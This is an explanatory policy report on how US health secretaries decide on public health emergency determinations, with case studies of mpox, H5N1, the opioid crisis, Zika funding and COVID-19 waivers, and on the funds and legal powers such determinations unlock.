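Mpox, which officials still called monkeypox in 2022, causes fever and painful sores. CDC confirmed the first US case of that year's outbreak, in a Massachusetts man, on May 18. Most later patients were men who had sex with men. In June, WHO's committee advised against declaring an emergency. The committee was divided again in July, and most members opposed a declaration, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency on July 23.

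Critics in the United States complained that Secretary Becerra had waited too long to declare mpox an emergency. San Francisco and New York State declared their own emergencies in late July, while activists and members of Congress pressed him to follow. On July 28 Becerra said that HHS was still considering whether to do so. It had already ordered more vaccine and expanded testing, and he noted that states controlled much of the data and the local response. When he made the determination on August 4, known US cases had more than doubled since WHO's declaration 12 days earlier.

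The country was short of mpox vaccine, even though the government owned a large supply. Much of it was in bulk storage in Denmark and had not been put into vials. LaFraniere, Weiland and Stolberg reported in The New York Times on August 3, 2022, that HHS had failed to order the bottling early enough. By the time it did, the manufacturer had promised its production line to other customers. HHS already had a contract with the company, so it could have placed the order in May without declaring a public health emergency.

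Testing had been another bottleneck, but commercial laboratories began testing in July, and capacity rose well above demand before the determination. On August 9, the FDA stretched the vaccine supply by allowing clinics to inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin. This also relied on a separate emergency use finding. In 2013, Congress had removed the requirement for a Section 319 determination before the FDA could take such a step.

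In 2024, GAO found that state and local officials had struggled to get vaccine and tests during the mpox response, and that HHS had repeated mistakes from earlier emergencies. GAO recommended that the department set up a coordinated program to learn from each response. A better-timed determination would not have fixed those problems.

Becerra's critics could still argue that a declaration gets attention. It is plausible, but hard to prove, that an earlier one would have made senior officials ask where the vaccine was and warned men at risk sooner. On August 2, before any determination, the White House appointed two officials to coordinate the response. New cases peaked in early August, about when Becerra acted, and then fell as men changed their behavior and more of them got vaccinated. The determination came too late to have contributed much to that decline.

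### Outbreaks without a determination

Since 2024, when H5N1 bird flu spread through American dairy herds, it has been the main test of whether to declare an emergency early. RAND researchers called for a determination in December 2024, when the country had 61 confirmed human cases, two of them of unknown origin. They argued that it would make money available for testing and surveillance and need not alarm anyone, since determinations for opioids and hurricanes were already in force.

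No Secretary appears to have made a public health emergency determination for H5N1 bird flu by early December 2026. ASPR's list had none as of August 7. In October, while Washington State was investigating new human cases of bird flu, Secretary Kennedy made a determination for Hurricane Isaias, which is listed in CMS's *Current emergencies*.

As of November 23, CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) counted 75 human infections and three deaths since 2024. A second Oregon case two days later brought the total to 76. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) reported in a December assessment, reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), that 46 of the 76 people had been exposed to dairy cattle, 24 to poultry operations and three to other animals. Investigators could not identify a source for the other three. One of the recent patients, a Washington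 dairy worker, died on November 1. According to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026), this was the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings.

CDC has found no person-to-person spread in the United States and still rates the risk to the public as low. Two years after RAND's warning, there have been only 15 more known cases. So far this supports the decision to wait, but the RAND researchers worried that too little testing would hide the spread, which would also keep the count low.

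A Section 319 determination would also have done little to secure the nationwide cattle testing, cow vaccines and compensation for farmers that they asked for. These are matters for the Department of Agriculture, and finding an emergency gives the HHS Secretary no power over cattle. In December 2026, state agriculture officials were still urging the federal government to prioritize approval of a vaccine for dairy cows, according to *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds* (Hassanein, 2026).

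HHS had meanwhile taken a narrower step that let it prepare tests and medicines without declaring that an emergency had begun. In July 2024 Becerra found a "significant potential for a public health emergency" from pandemic influenza viruses (HHS, *Declaration of Emergency Pursuant to the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, 2024). The American Hospital Association noted that this let the FDA extend expiration dates and authorize unapproved products for H5N1.

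Kennedy took a similar approach to hantavirus in May 2026. The Andes strain, which can pass between people, had broken out on the cruise ship Hondius, and the government brought 18 passengers home. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Hantavirus Outbreak and Considerations for Congress* (2026) reported no US cases of the strain and 41 people being monitored as of May 14. Kennedy issued a PREP Act declaration (Federal Register, 2026). A Secretary can base such a declaration on a "credible risk" of a future emergency. HHS later closed the response, reporting no sustained transmission in the country. It credited its own efforts, though the virus might not have spread far anyway.

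US health secretaries do not always follow WHO in declaring emergencies, as two Ebola outbreaks show. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General declared an international emergency on May 17 over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Fortune (2026) reported that CDC activated its emergency response center and planned to send more staff, but rated the risk to the United States as low. As of August, ASPR's list has no determination for that outbreak. It also has none for the West African epidemic of 2014, although doctors diagnosed four people with Ebola in the United States that year and Congress approved more than $5 billion for the response.

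### False alarm and delay

A Secretary can err by declaring an emergency over a threat that fades or by waiting while one grows. The choice depends on the probability of a serious outbreak (*p*), the harm from a false alarm (*F*) and the harm that an earlier declaration would prevent (*D*). The Secretary should declare when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *D*). If delay would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, any chance of a serious outbreak above 5 percent is enough.

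*D* is easy to exaggerate because it includes only the harm that the declaration itself would prevent, which may be a tiny fraction of the harm from the disease. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but finding an emergency 11 days earlier would probably have saved few of them, because the tests would still have been faulty. For Zika, *D* was larger relative to the outbreak, since the determination paid for mosquito control workers whom Puerto Rico needed.

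*F* is usually small under Section 319, since the finding mainly loosens rules. The greater harm is to credibility, because people may ignore the next emergency if officials declare many that come to nothing. The best-known American false alarm, the swine flu scare of 1976, did much more damage because the government acted on it at full scale. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, it vaccinated more than 40 million people against a virus that never spread widely. It stopped the campaign when some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. An early finding that mainly loosens rules, with a separate later decision about mass vaccination, would reduce this risk.

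Nobody could have ruled out a severe H1N1 pandemic on April 26, because officials didn't know how many people in Mexico had caught the virus, including those with mild illness who never saw a doctor. Two weeks later, *Pandemic Potential of a Strain of Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009) estimated that about 1 in 250 infected people there had died. CDC's later figures imply about 1 in 5,000 for the United States. The countries differ, but the gap shows how uncertain the best early estimates were. Johnson's determination was reasonable given what he knew, even though the virus proved milder than many feared.

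For COVID-19, the most useful thing officials could have learned was whether the virus was already spreading among Americans with no link to China. With a working test, they could have found this out in February by testing a sample of hospital patients with unexplained pneumonia. They would have learned more this way than from another week of counting cases among travelers.

The delays over Zika and mpox are harder to defend, because the important evidence arrived well before the determinations. By mid-April 2016, CDC knew that Zika was spreading in Puerto Rico and that it harmed fetuses. On June 23, 2022, 42 days before Becerra's mpox determination, New York City opened its first mpox vaccine clinic and had to turn people away within hours. This showed that people at risk wanted protection that the government could not supply.

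For H5N1, the sign to watch for is infection without animal contact, especially several cases in one household or among health workers. Antibody tests on the families of infected farmworkers could also reveal unnoticed spread. Both require officials to investigate each case and publish what they find. When Oregon reported its second case in November 2026, ECDC noted that no further epidemiological details were available.

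## The 2017 opioid declaration and emergencies that build slowly

For each infectious outbreak, critics could count the days from the first known case until the Secretary acted, but the opioid crisis had no such starting point. Doctors began prescribing opioid painkillers much more freely in the 1990s. Heroin deaths climbed after 2010, and from about 2013 dealers increasingly sold illegally made fentanyl, a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. CDC's counts show how far deaths had risen by the time HHS declared an emergency in October 2017.

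| Year | All drug overdose deaths | Deaths involving opioids | Change in opioid deaths from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 16,849 | 8,050 | n/a |
| 2010 | 38,329 | 21,089 | +3% |
| 2013 | 43,982 | 25,052 | +8% |
| 2014 | 47,055 | 28,647 | +14% |
| 2015 | 52,404 | 33,091 | +16% |
| 2016 | 63,632 | 42,249 | +28% |
| 2017 | 70,237 | 47,600 | +13% |

### From the commission to the determination

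In March 2017, President Trump set up a commission on the opioid crisis, chaired by Governor Chris Christie of New Jersey. The most urgent recommendation in its July 31 interim report was to declare an emergency. The commission compared the death toll to a September 11 attack every three weeks. It asked for a declaration under either the Public Health Service Act or the Stafford Act, hoping this would push Congress to provide money and the public to take the danger seriously.

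On August 8, HHS Secretary Tom Price said the government could do what was needed without declaring an emergency, but two days later Trump said the crisis was a national emergency. Hodge (2019), in *Opioid Public Health Emergencies*, treats that remark as a statement of intention. No formal document followed for 11 weeks. On October 26, after Price had resigned, Trump directed Acting Secretary Eric Hargan to act under Section 319, and Hargan determined the same day that a public health emergency existed nationwide.

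In 2017, Trump did not declare a national emergency for opioids under the National Emergencies Act, or an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act. Many people missed the difference. A year later, the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration hasn't used full authorities to fight opioid epidemic* called the 2017 declaration a national emergency. Trump did declare a national emergency over illicit drugs in 2025, but he used it to impose tariffs.

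White House officials told reporters that the Stafford Act was better suited to short disasters in a particular place. They had a point, since the Act pays for work such as clearing debris and rebuilding, and FEMA was already dealing with Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. Section 319 was an easier fit because opioid addiction is a disorder, which the section expressly covers, and Hargan did not have to wait for governors to ask.

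An article published by the American Bar Association in January 2018 described two groups that criticized the choice. Some wanted a full national emergency to free up more resources, and others doubted that it was useful to call a long-term, complex epidemic an emergency at all. The first group was right that treatment needed money, but a declaration under the National Emergencies Act would not have supplied much. Together with Hargan's determination, it would mainly have allowed waivers of Medicare and Medicaid rules.

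### Three powers out of seventeen

The determination had little visible effect at first. Ehley (2018), in *Trump administration extending opioid emergency declaration*, reported that the administration had accomplished little under it in three months. American Oversight, a watchdog group, asked HHS for records of every action it had taken under the determination, and HHS replied that it had none. HHS may still have acted under it, since a department may not file its work by the legal power it used.

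A group of Democratic senators asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Opioid Crisis* (2018) identified 17 powers that a public health emergency makes available and found that the government had used three of them by July 2018:

- HHS waived the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally requires the White House budget office to review a federal survey. This let it quickly survey more than 13,000 health care providers about buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, and what stopped them from prescribing it. More than 5,000 had replied by April 2018.
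- HHS waived public notice for Medicaid projects on addiction treatment in Louisiana and New Hampshire. Officials must normally take comments for 30 days and wait at least 45 days before deciding.
- The National Institutes of Health sped up funding for research on medicines for addiction and overdose. The law requires it to do so in a public health emergency.

Even these uses did not all require Hargan's declaration. GAO noted that the research power may be available without a formal declaration. The paperwork waiver also covers a disease or disorder that is not yet an emergency but is likely to become one.

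Officials told GAO why they had not used the other 14 powers. The numbers below add up to 15 because officials gave two reasons for not using the telemedicine power.

| Officials' reason | Number | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Better suited to short emergencies or damaged buildings | 5 | Disaster medical teams, volunteer medical corps, uniformed health officers, relief from grant rules, relief from reporting deadlines |
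| Nobody eligible had asked | 3 | HIV program waivers, grants for temporary workers, reassignment of state health staff |
| Other powers would do | 3 | Emergency fund, temporary hiring, telemedicine |
| Medicines might reach the illegal market | 2 | Telemedicine, exemption from drug tracing rules |
| Depended on the emergency fund | 1 | Supplies in place of grant money |
| Legal conditions not met | 1 | Adjusted Medicare drug prices |

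Three out of 17 is not a good measure of effort, although Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review showed that Trump had broken his promises on opioids. Congress wrote many of these powers with storms and epidemics in mind. Extending a grant deadline for a health department whose building has collapsed, for example, does nothing for people addicted to fentanyl. States also had reasons not to apply for some of the help. The worker grants, which had sent $6 million to Puerto Rico for Zika, went unclaimed partly because the Department of Labor had a separate program for places hurt by opioids. That program gave six states more than $22 million in July 2018.

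The failure to use the telemedicine waiver is harder to excuse. Federal law generally requires a practitioner to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled substance, such as buprenorphine. During a public health emergency, the HHS Secretary can lift that rule if the Attorney General agrees. Officials told GAO that the law already had other exceptions, and that they worried about drug diversion and quality of care.

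In March 2020 the government used this power for the first time, under the COVID-19 determination, which let patients start buprenorphine without an office visit. Tanz and colleagues found in 2023 that the share of opioid overdose deaths involving buprenorphine did not rise afterwards. Officials in 2018 did not have that evidence, but they could have tried the change in a few areas, because the law lets the Secretary choose where it applies.

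### Thirty-five renewals

HHS gave specific reasons for the early renewals. In April 2018, its addiction and mental health agency, SAMHSA, recommended renewing the declaration for another 90 days because provisional figures showed deaths still rising in 2017. It also cited a rise of almost 30 percent in emergency department visits for suspected opioid overdoses between the third quarters of 2016 and 2017. By July 2018, HHS cited only the "continued consequences" of the crisis.

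HHS still uses that phrase. The renewals it issued in December 2025 and March 2026 are each one sentence long and identical except for the dates. Neither includes a death count, a power the department needs, or a condition for ending the emergency. The stated reason is so general that it applies whether deaths are rising or falling. Secretary Kennedy extended the emergency in March 2025 while deaths were falling, according to NHPR's *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop* (2025).

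ASPR lists 35 renewals of the opioid emergency. Hargan signed one, Azar 12, Becerra 16 and Kennedy six, so administrations of both parties have extended it. The latest listed renewal is dated June 4, 2026, and would have expired by mid-September. It is unclear whether Kennedy renewed the emergency again, since a determination can lapse without any announcement.

Annual overdose deaths from all drugs passed 100,000 in 2021 and peaked at about 108,000 in 2022. The death rate then fell almost 30 percent in two years, mostly because fewer people died from fentanyl, according to SHADAC's *U.S. Overdose Death Rate Dropped Nearly 30% in Two Years*. CDC's provisional estimate for 2025 is 69,973 deaths, down from 81,313 in 2024 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures*, 2026). Deaths fell 12 percent in the year ending March 2026 but rose in 430 counties (Jennings,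 *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, 2026).

The determination probably contributed little to the decline in deaths. Deaths rose for most of its first five years, and when they fell in the United States, they also fell in Canada. Researchers have suggested several causes for the decline, including wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone, better access to treatment, weaker or scarcer fentanyl, and a shrinking number of people at high risk. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) draws parallels with COVID-19 and homicide, which would suggest causes much broader than drug policy.

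### What a long emergency is for

Defenders of the determination say that it draws attention and removes small obstacles. SAMHSA officials told GAO that it had spurred more action across HHS and underlined the urgency of work already under way. States had similar hopes for their own declarations. PBS reported that Virginia declared an opioid emergency just before Thanksgiving so that families would discuss addiction over the holiday. In Massachusetts, which also declared an emergency, the number of people prescribed opioids fell by 24 percent between 2015 and 2017, a drop the state medical society credited to a prescription monitoring program. But about 2,000 people a year were still dying there, and by then fentanyl was killing far more of them than prescribed pills were.

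The obstacles were small, but with so many people dying, even slightly shorter delays could matter. A survey that spends months in review gives officials old answers, and people who need treatment now may not survive a long wait for a Medicaid project.

Critics reply that an emergency renewed indefinitely becomes an ordinary way of governing. Elsea and colleagues note that the National Emergencies Act has had the same problem. ASPR calls the opioid emergency the longest-running public health emergency in US history. It says renewals sustain coordination and preserve "key flexibilities", and that these also help HHS prepare for mass poisonings with opioids. But when Kennedy renewed the determination, Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid crisis emergency renewed by HHS* listed its uses as collecting information, speeding up treatment projects and supporting research. GAO had found the same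 three uses in 2018.

If HHS needs to waive a rule for eight years, the rule probably needs changing. Congress and agencies can change rules through ordinary procedures, without a public health emergency, and for opioids they often have. In December 2022, Congress abolished the special registration that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. In March 2023, the FDA approved a naloxone nasal spray for sale without a prescription.

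Permanent waivers also have a drawback, even when they seem harmless. The notice period that HHS skipped in Louisiana and New Hampshire lets patients and doctors object to changes in Medicaid. Skipping it may be reasonable in the first weeks of an epidemic, but it is much less reasonable years into a crisis, when officials have had time to plan. The argument that a declaration draws attention also weakens with each renewal. A president's speech can get a country to notice a problem, but a 35th renewal by form letter probably can't.

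### Choosing a trigger

Section 319 does not define when a gradual harm becomes an emergency. Congress could tie the finding to the level of harm, to how fast the harm is growing, or to the failure of the government's ordinary powers.

A fixed level is the easiest to check. If Congress had set it at 40,000 overdose deaths a year, the country would have crossed it in 2011, six years before Hargan acted. But any number is somewhat arbitrary. Car crashes also kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and no Secretary has found them to be a public health emergency. A fixed level also gives no warning while a problem is still small, and an emergency based on it never ends if deaths settle just above that level.

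A growth rate can give an earlier warning. Opioid deaths rose by more than 10 percent in both 2014 and 2015. A rule requiring two such years in a row would have been met in December 2016, when CDC published its final 2015 figures, ten months before the determination. A rule requiring a 25 percent rise in one year would have been met too late, because the final 2016 figures did not appear until December 2017. Faster data would help, and CDC (2026) has launched a central page for tracking overdose trends. But growth is misleading once a problem is large. Overdose deaths rose by only about 1 percent in 2022, the deadliest year, so a rule based on growth would not have been met.

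The two tests now lead to opposite conclusions. The estimate for 2025 is almost the same as the 70,237 deaths in 2017, when Hargan found an emergency, so the level of deaths still points to one. But deaths are falling quickly, so under the growth test the emergency is over. HHS officials told GAO that rising rates of death and addiction were the main reasons for the original finding. If the department still relied on those reasons, it would have had trouble justifying its recent renewals.

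Testing whether ordinary powers have failed means identifying what the government needs to do but cannot already do lawfully. Even without a determination, the Secretary has broad powers, which according to ASPR include supporting research into any disease. Price was in effect applying this test in August 2017 when he said that a declaration was unnecessary. He was mostly right, but the rule on in-person examinations was a barrier that an emergency finding could remove. The test's weakness is that officials judge their own powers. A Secretary reluctant to declare an emergency can always say that existing powers are enough, and one eager to declare can neglect those powers and then report that they have failed.

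Congress could combine the tests. If a harm reached a set level or growth rate, the Secretary would have to publish a review, but this would not automatically create an emergency. To then make a determination for a gradual harm, the Secretary would have to name the rule that was blocking a response. At each renewal, the Secretary would list the powers used in the previous 90 days and explain why the department still needed them. This approach would have allowed an opioid emergency in 2017 or earlier, but renewing it 35 times would have been hard.

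Arizona Governor Doug Ducey declared an opioid emergency in June 2017, and the state began requiring health providers to report suspected overdoses within 24 hours. Officials used what they learned to draft a law, which the legislature passed in January 2018. Ducey ended the emergency that May. Arizonans were still dying of overdoses, but the state had finished the work he had declared the emergency to do.

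## The Public Health Emergency Fund and declarations without money

When Acting Secretary Hargan made the opioid determination in October 2017, he gained access to the Public Health Emergency Fund, which held about $57,000. The Intercept (2017) calculated that this was roughly two cents for each American addicted to opioids. The fund holds almost exactly the same amount nine years later.

### A fund with no ceiling and no deposits

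Congress created the Public Health Emergency Fund in 1983. Under 42 U.S.C. 247d(b), the Secretary can use the fund once an emergency exists, or after determining that there is significant potential for one. The money may pay for grants, contracts, investigations, disease surveillance, advanced research on medical countermeasures, and coordination between governments and health care providers. It may also pay for anything else the Secretary considers appropriate, so almost any emergency spending would qualify.

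The same subsection authorizes Congress to put "such sums as may be necessary" into the fund. An authorization sets up a program and permits Congress to pay for it, but supplies no money. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, a separate law that lets an agency draw a stated amount from the Treasury. Different committees write the two kinds of law, so the health committees can authorize unlimited money for a fund that the appropriations committees leave empty.

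The $30 million with which Congress reportedly began the fund in 1983 was probably an authorization, not an appropriation. Respiratory Therapy, a trade magazine, called it an allocation, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) lists appropriations only in 1987 and 1993. The magazine also reported that Congress raised the fund's limit to $45 million in 1990. Congress replaced the dollar limit with the open-ended wording in 2000. In 2019 it added the list of permitted uses and let the Secretary draw on the fund before an emergency begins. It deposited no money in the fund either time.

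HHS last used the fund in 1993, for a hantavirus outbreak in the Southwest. Route Fifty's *Trump Opioid Declaration Falls Short in One Key Area—Money* (2017) put the balance at $57,000 in June 2017, and GAO found about the same amount in June 2023. The latest figure, from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), is $56,508. Officials told GAO that the balance was too small to be useful.

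In 2017 critics used the figure against President Trump, which was a little unfair, since his predecessors had left the fund in the same state. Officials said they would use that year's budget talks to urge Congress to refill it, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Laura Hanen of the National Association of County and City Health Officials raised a stronger objection, telling Route Fifty that an emergency declaration brings a 90-day surge, while the opioid crisis needed a lot of money over a long period. Even a full fund would have been a poor fit for the crisis, because Congress meant it for immediate needs.

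### Zika and the 220-day wait

Zika was a much better fit for a fund of this kind, but HHS had to respond to it without one in 2016. The Obama administration asked Congress for $1.885 billion on February 22. President Obama signed a law providing $1.108 billion on September 29, 220 days after the request and 48 days after Secretary Burwell's determination for Puerto Rico. The Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* gives the amounts at each stage, shown here in millions of dollars.

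| | Request, February | House bill, May | Senate bill, May | House–Senate agreement, June | Law, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 828 | 170 | 449 | 476 | 394 |
| National Institutes of Health | 130 | 230 | 200 | 230 | 152 |
| Other HHS spending | 551 | 103 | 201 | 227 | 387 |
| State Department and foreign aid | 376 | 119 | 258 | 175 | 175 |
| Total | 1,885 | 622 | 1,108 | 1,108 | 1,108 |
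| Cuts to other funds in the same bill | 0 | 622 | 10 | 760 | 400 |

The Senate had already approved the final total on May 19, and Congress spent the next four months arguing about the conditions. The House bill offset every dollar with cuts elsewhere, mostly to unspent Ebola money. The June agreement offset about two-thirds of the total, mainly with money set aside under the Affordable Care Act. It also limited which clinics could receive $95 million in grants. Opponents said this would shut out some providers affiliated with Planned Parenthood. Planned Parenthood's partner in Puerto Rico, where most of the cases were, would not have qualified.

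The agreement failed in the Senate on June 28, on July 14 and, after a seven-week recess, on September 6. On September 22, Senator Mitch McConnell proposed putting the money into a larger bill to keep the government open after September 30. That bill failed twice on September 27, because some senators wanted help for Flint, Michigan, whose water was contaminated. It passed the next day. The government funding deadline probably did more to secure the Zika money than Burwell's determination.

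Meanwhile the administration took money from other programs. In April it identified $589 million to redirect, of which $510 million had been meant for Ebola, and in August HHS moved another $81 million to vaccine work. Nearly half of the April money came from the US Agency for International Development. CDC received $222 million for work such as testing, mosquito control and tracking infected pregnant women. The administration also took $44 million from grants that help states prepare for emergencies, but Congress later restored that money.

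Republicans had argued from the start that the administration should use $2.7 billion in unspent Ebola money before asking for more (Medical Xpress, *New appeals for Zika funds amid resistance in US Congress*, 2016). In July, some members pointed out that agencies had not yet committed much of the money they had moved in April. This was a reasonable objection to the size of the request, though uncommitted money may still have a planned use.

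Redirecting money also took time. Officials told GAO that they had to check whether they could lawfully spend Ebola money on Zika vaccines, and what would happen to the programs that lost it. CDC could not find federal money to produce advice for pregnant women in Puerto Rico and eventually used private donations. Work on vaccines, tests and ways to remove the virus from donated blood slowed until Congress acted.

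Congress can move faster. In 2009 it approved money for H1N1 in 55 days. But officials told GAO that just preparing a request and getting it approved within the administration can take two to three months, long enough for a mosquito-borne outbreak to last through most of a season.

### The reserve that Congress does fund

In 2018 Congress created a second fund, the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, and gave it to CDC. The fund becomes available when the Secretary either makes a Section 319 determination for an infectious disease or finds that a serious infectious disease emergency could be imminent. The second route requires no Section 319 determination, and Secretaries have used it repeatedly.

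| Threat | Secretary opened the reserve | Section 319 determination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | January 22, 2020 | January 31, 2020 | $104.4 million |
| Ebola in Africa | February 2021 | None | $29.3 million |
| Mpox | June 17, 2022 | August 4, 2022 | $77.1 million |

The amounts are what CDC had committed by May 2023, according to GAO. For COVID-19, the money went to airport screening, quarantine, laboratory equipment and staff costs. Secretary Azar opened the reserve four days before Senator Schumer urged HHS to declare an emergency and release the money. CDC later used nearly all of the roughly $105 million the reserve held at the time.

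HHS officials credit the reserve with helping to contain the 2021 Ebola outbreaks early. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody knows how far the virus would have spread without the reserve. But it clearly spared them the search for money that had slowed the Zika response.

The reserve looks less useful in the mpox response. Secretary Becerra opened it seven weeks before he declared mpox a public health emergency, but CDC had committed only $6 million of it by the end of September 2022, when cases had been falling for weeks. CDC committed the other $71 million later, much of it to help state and local health departments with vaccination. HHS also needed far more money than the reserve could supply. It spent $472 million on mpox vaccine, using money from Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures against deliberate attacks, and from a program for radiological and nuclear threats.

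On June 18, 2026, CDC again turned to emergency money, making $107 million available for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (The Straits Times, *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response*, 2026). Serrari Group, a financial education site, said the money came from the reserve. ASPR's list showed no Section 319 determination for the outbreak as of August.

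Congress has put $875 million into the reserve since 2019, including $600 million in March 2020. A budget record from the Office of Management and Budget (2026) shows $527.9 million available in June 2026, so the Ebola money would use about a fifth of that. Congress has recently added $25 million a year, and at that rate replacing the Ebola money would take more than four years. The administration requested no money for the reserve for fiscal year 2027, according to CDC's budget table.

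The reserve can cover the first weeks of a large outbreak but not the whole response. Six days after CDC's announcement, the White House was planning to ask Congress for more than $1.4 billion for Ebola (Hunnicutt, 2026, *Exclusive-Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress*). The plan included $800 million for the humanitarian response, part of which would fund a quarantine center in Kenya for exposed Americans.

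CDC's reserve also can't be spent on a chemical spill, a radiation leak or a hurricane. FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund can pay HHS for medical work after a disaster, as it did in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, but only if the President has made a Stafford Act declaration. For a health emergency that is neither infectious nor a declared disaster, such as the opioid crisis, HHS has only the $56,508 in the Public Health Emergency Fund.

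### Why Congress leaves the first fund empty

Congress most likely hasn't filled the fund because doing so would mean giving up control over spending. Section 319 sets so few conditions that a Secretary could open the fund with a one-sentence finding and spend the money on almost anything. The law requires a report to Congress only after the end of the year. Lawmakers would also lose the chance to attach conditions to the money. In 2016, they held up Zika funding for four months over such conditions.

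The rules for CDC's reserve support this explanation. CDC must notify the House and Senate appropriations committees before it uses the money, send them a detailed spending plan within 15 days, and update the plan every 90 days until the money is gone. Congress has added to this fund every year, so it seems willing to save for emergencies but prefers a fund with a narrower purpose and closer supervision.

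Budget rules may also discourage Congress from saving for the next outbreak. A deposit made in an ordinary year competes with cancer research and every other health program for a limited total. If Congress waits for a crisis, it can designate the money as an emergency requirement, which in effect exempts it from spending limits.

Reformers have proposed several ways to get money to HHS sooner. GAO describes a House bill from the 2019–2020 Congress that would have put $5 billion into the Public Health Emergency Fund. A Senate bill from the following Congress would have supplied money automatically whenever the Secretary declared an emergency over an infectious outbreak, a bioterrorist attack or a disaster. Neither bill became law. HHS asked for $50 million for fiscal year 2024, and for permission to move more money into its emergency account from other programs' budgets.

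Automatic funding would have avoided the Zika delay. But if a determination released hundreds of millions of dollars, every affected state would have a financial reason to press for one, and the Secretary would have a reason to renew it. A safer version would release a fixed amount once per emergency, under the reporting rules that already apply to CDC's reserve. Fifty million dollars would pay for some early work, though CDC used twice that in the first months of COVID-19.

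### What a declaration can do without money

A declaration with no fund behind it can still change how officials use their existing money and staff. The National Association of Counties' *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis* lists temporary hiring, looser telemedicine rules and limits on the liability of volunteer health workers. States can also gain access to federal supply schedules, which are contracts at prices the federal government has already negotiated. A health department with a fixed budget can then buy supplies without running its own bidding process.

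If the President has also made a declaration, the largest sums can come through Medicare and Medicaid waivers, because those programs pay for covered care without a special appropriation. A finding can also release money from another department's budget, as it did with the Department of Labor's grants for Zika workers.

These powers help most when a rule is the obstacle, and much less when a health department needs more vaccine, tests or people. A governor can ask to move a federally funded nurse from a clinic to an outbreak, but the clinic then has one fewer nurse.

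## COVID-19 and the legal powers a declaration switches on

Congress paid for most of the COVID-19 response through separate laws, so Secretary Azar's January 2020 determination mattered mainly for the rules it helped change. CHDS, a homeland security center at the Naval Postgraduate School, counts more than 200 regulatory waivers between March 2020 and the end of the emergency in May 2023. But the measures most people remember, such as stay-at-home orders and the ban on evictions, did not depend on the determination.

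### What each power requires

| What must be in place | Powers available |
|---|---|
| The determination alone | Grants and contracts, hiring without a competition, paperwork waivers, longer reporting deadlines, adjusted Medicare drug prices |
| The determination and another official's request or consent | Reassignment of state health staff (a governor or tribe must ask), prescribing controlled drugs by telemedicine (the Attorney General must agree) |
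| The determination and a presidential emergency or disaster declaration | Section 1135 waivers of Medicare, Medicaid and medical privacy rules |
| The determination and a law specific to COVID-19 | Extra Medicaid money for states, Medicare telehealth at home, free tests, higher hospital payments for COVID-19 patients |
| A presidential declaration alone | Calling up military reserves, changing student loan terms, disaster aid |
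| A different health declaration | Emergency use of unapproved products, protection from lawsuits |
| No declaration | Quarantine, use of the national stockpile, disaster medical teams |

The powers in the first row are modest, partly because HHS can often do much the same without a determination, as ASPR notes for grants and temporary hiring.

Elsea and colleagues found that a determination could activate 16 sections of the U.S. Code, which vary greatly in importance. One lets military veterinarians treat animals anywhere in the country, and another lets HHS waive accreditation for a poison control center. Section 1135, the only one that also requires a presidential declaration, probably affects more patients than the other 15 combined.

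Elsea and colleagues left out laws that applied only to COVID-19, although some of these had the largest effects. Congress made many of the benefits in these laws last as long as the determination, rather than for a fixed number of months, so the Secretary's decision about the disease every 90 days also affected state budgets and insurance coverage.

### From a determination to a hospital bed in a hotel

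After Azar's determination, hospitals still had to wait for a presidential declaration before they could get relief from Medicare rules. The declaration could be made under either the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act, according to Section 1135 in the Social Security Administration's *Authority to Waive Requirements During National Emergencies*.

On March 13, President Trump declared in a proclamation, published in the Federal Register, that a national emergency had begun on March 1. The proclamation cited 1,645 infections in 47 states and the threat to hospitals, and it authorized the Secretary to use Section 1135. Trump also declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act that day. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* describes this combination as apparently unprecedented. Either declaration would have been enough for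 the waivers, but having both turned out to be useful three years later.

Azar then had to give Congress at least two days' notice of which rules he would waive, for whom, where and for how long. His waiver took effect at 6 p.m. on March 15, according to the National Law Review's *HHS Issues Section 1135 Waiver, and CMS Issues Blanket Waivers* (2020). It applied retroactively to March 1 and lasted 60 days. The Secretary could extend it for up to 60 days at a time while the emergency continued.

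Azar's waiver left the details to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs the two programs. CMS can review requests from individual hospitals or issue a blanket waiver for all of them. *COVID-19 Emergency Declaration Blanket Waivers for Health Care Providers* (CMS, 2020) said that hospitals could use the listed waivers without applying to CMS or notifying it.

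Medicare normally requires hospitals to provide care within their own departments, but CMS's *Hospitals* explains that during the COVID-19 emergency they could temporarily treat patients in hotels and community buildings, for example to keep infected patients away from others. Hospitals could also examine emergency patients off campus and put up temporary walls between beds. Outpatient surgery centers could enroll as hospitals.

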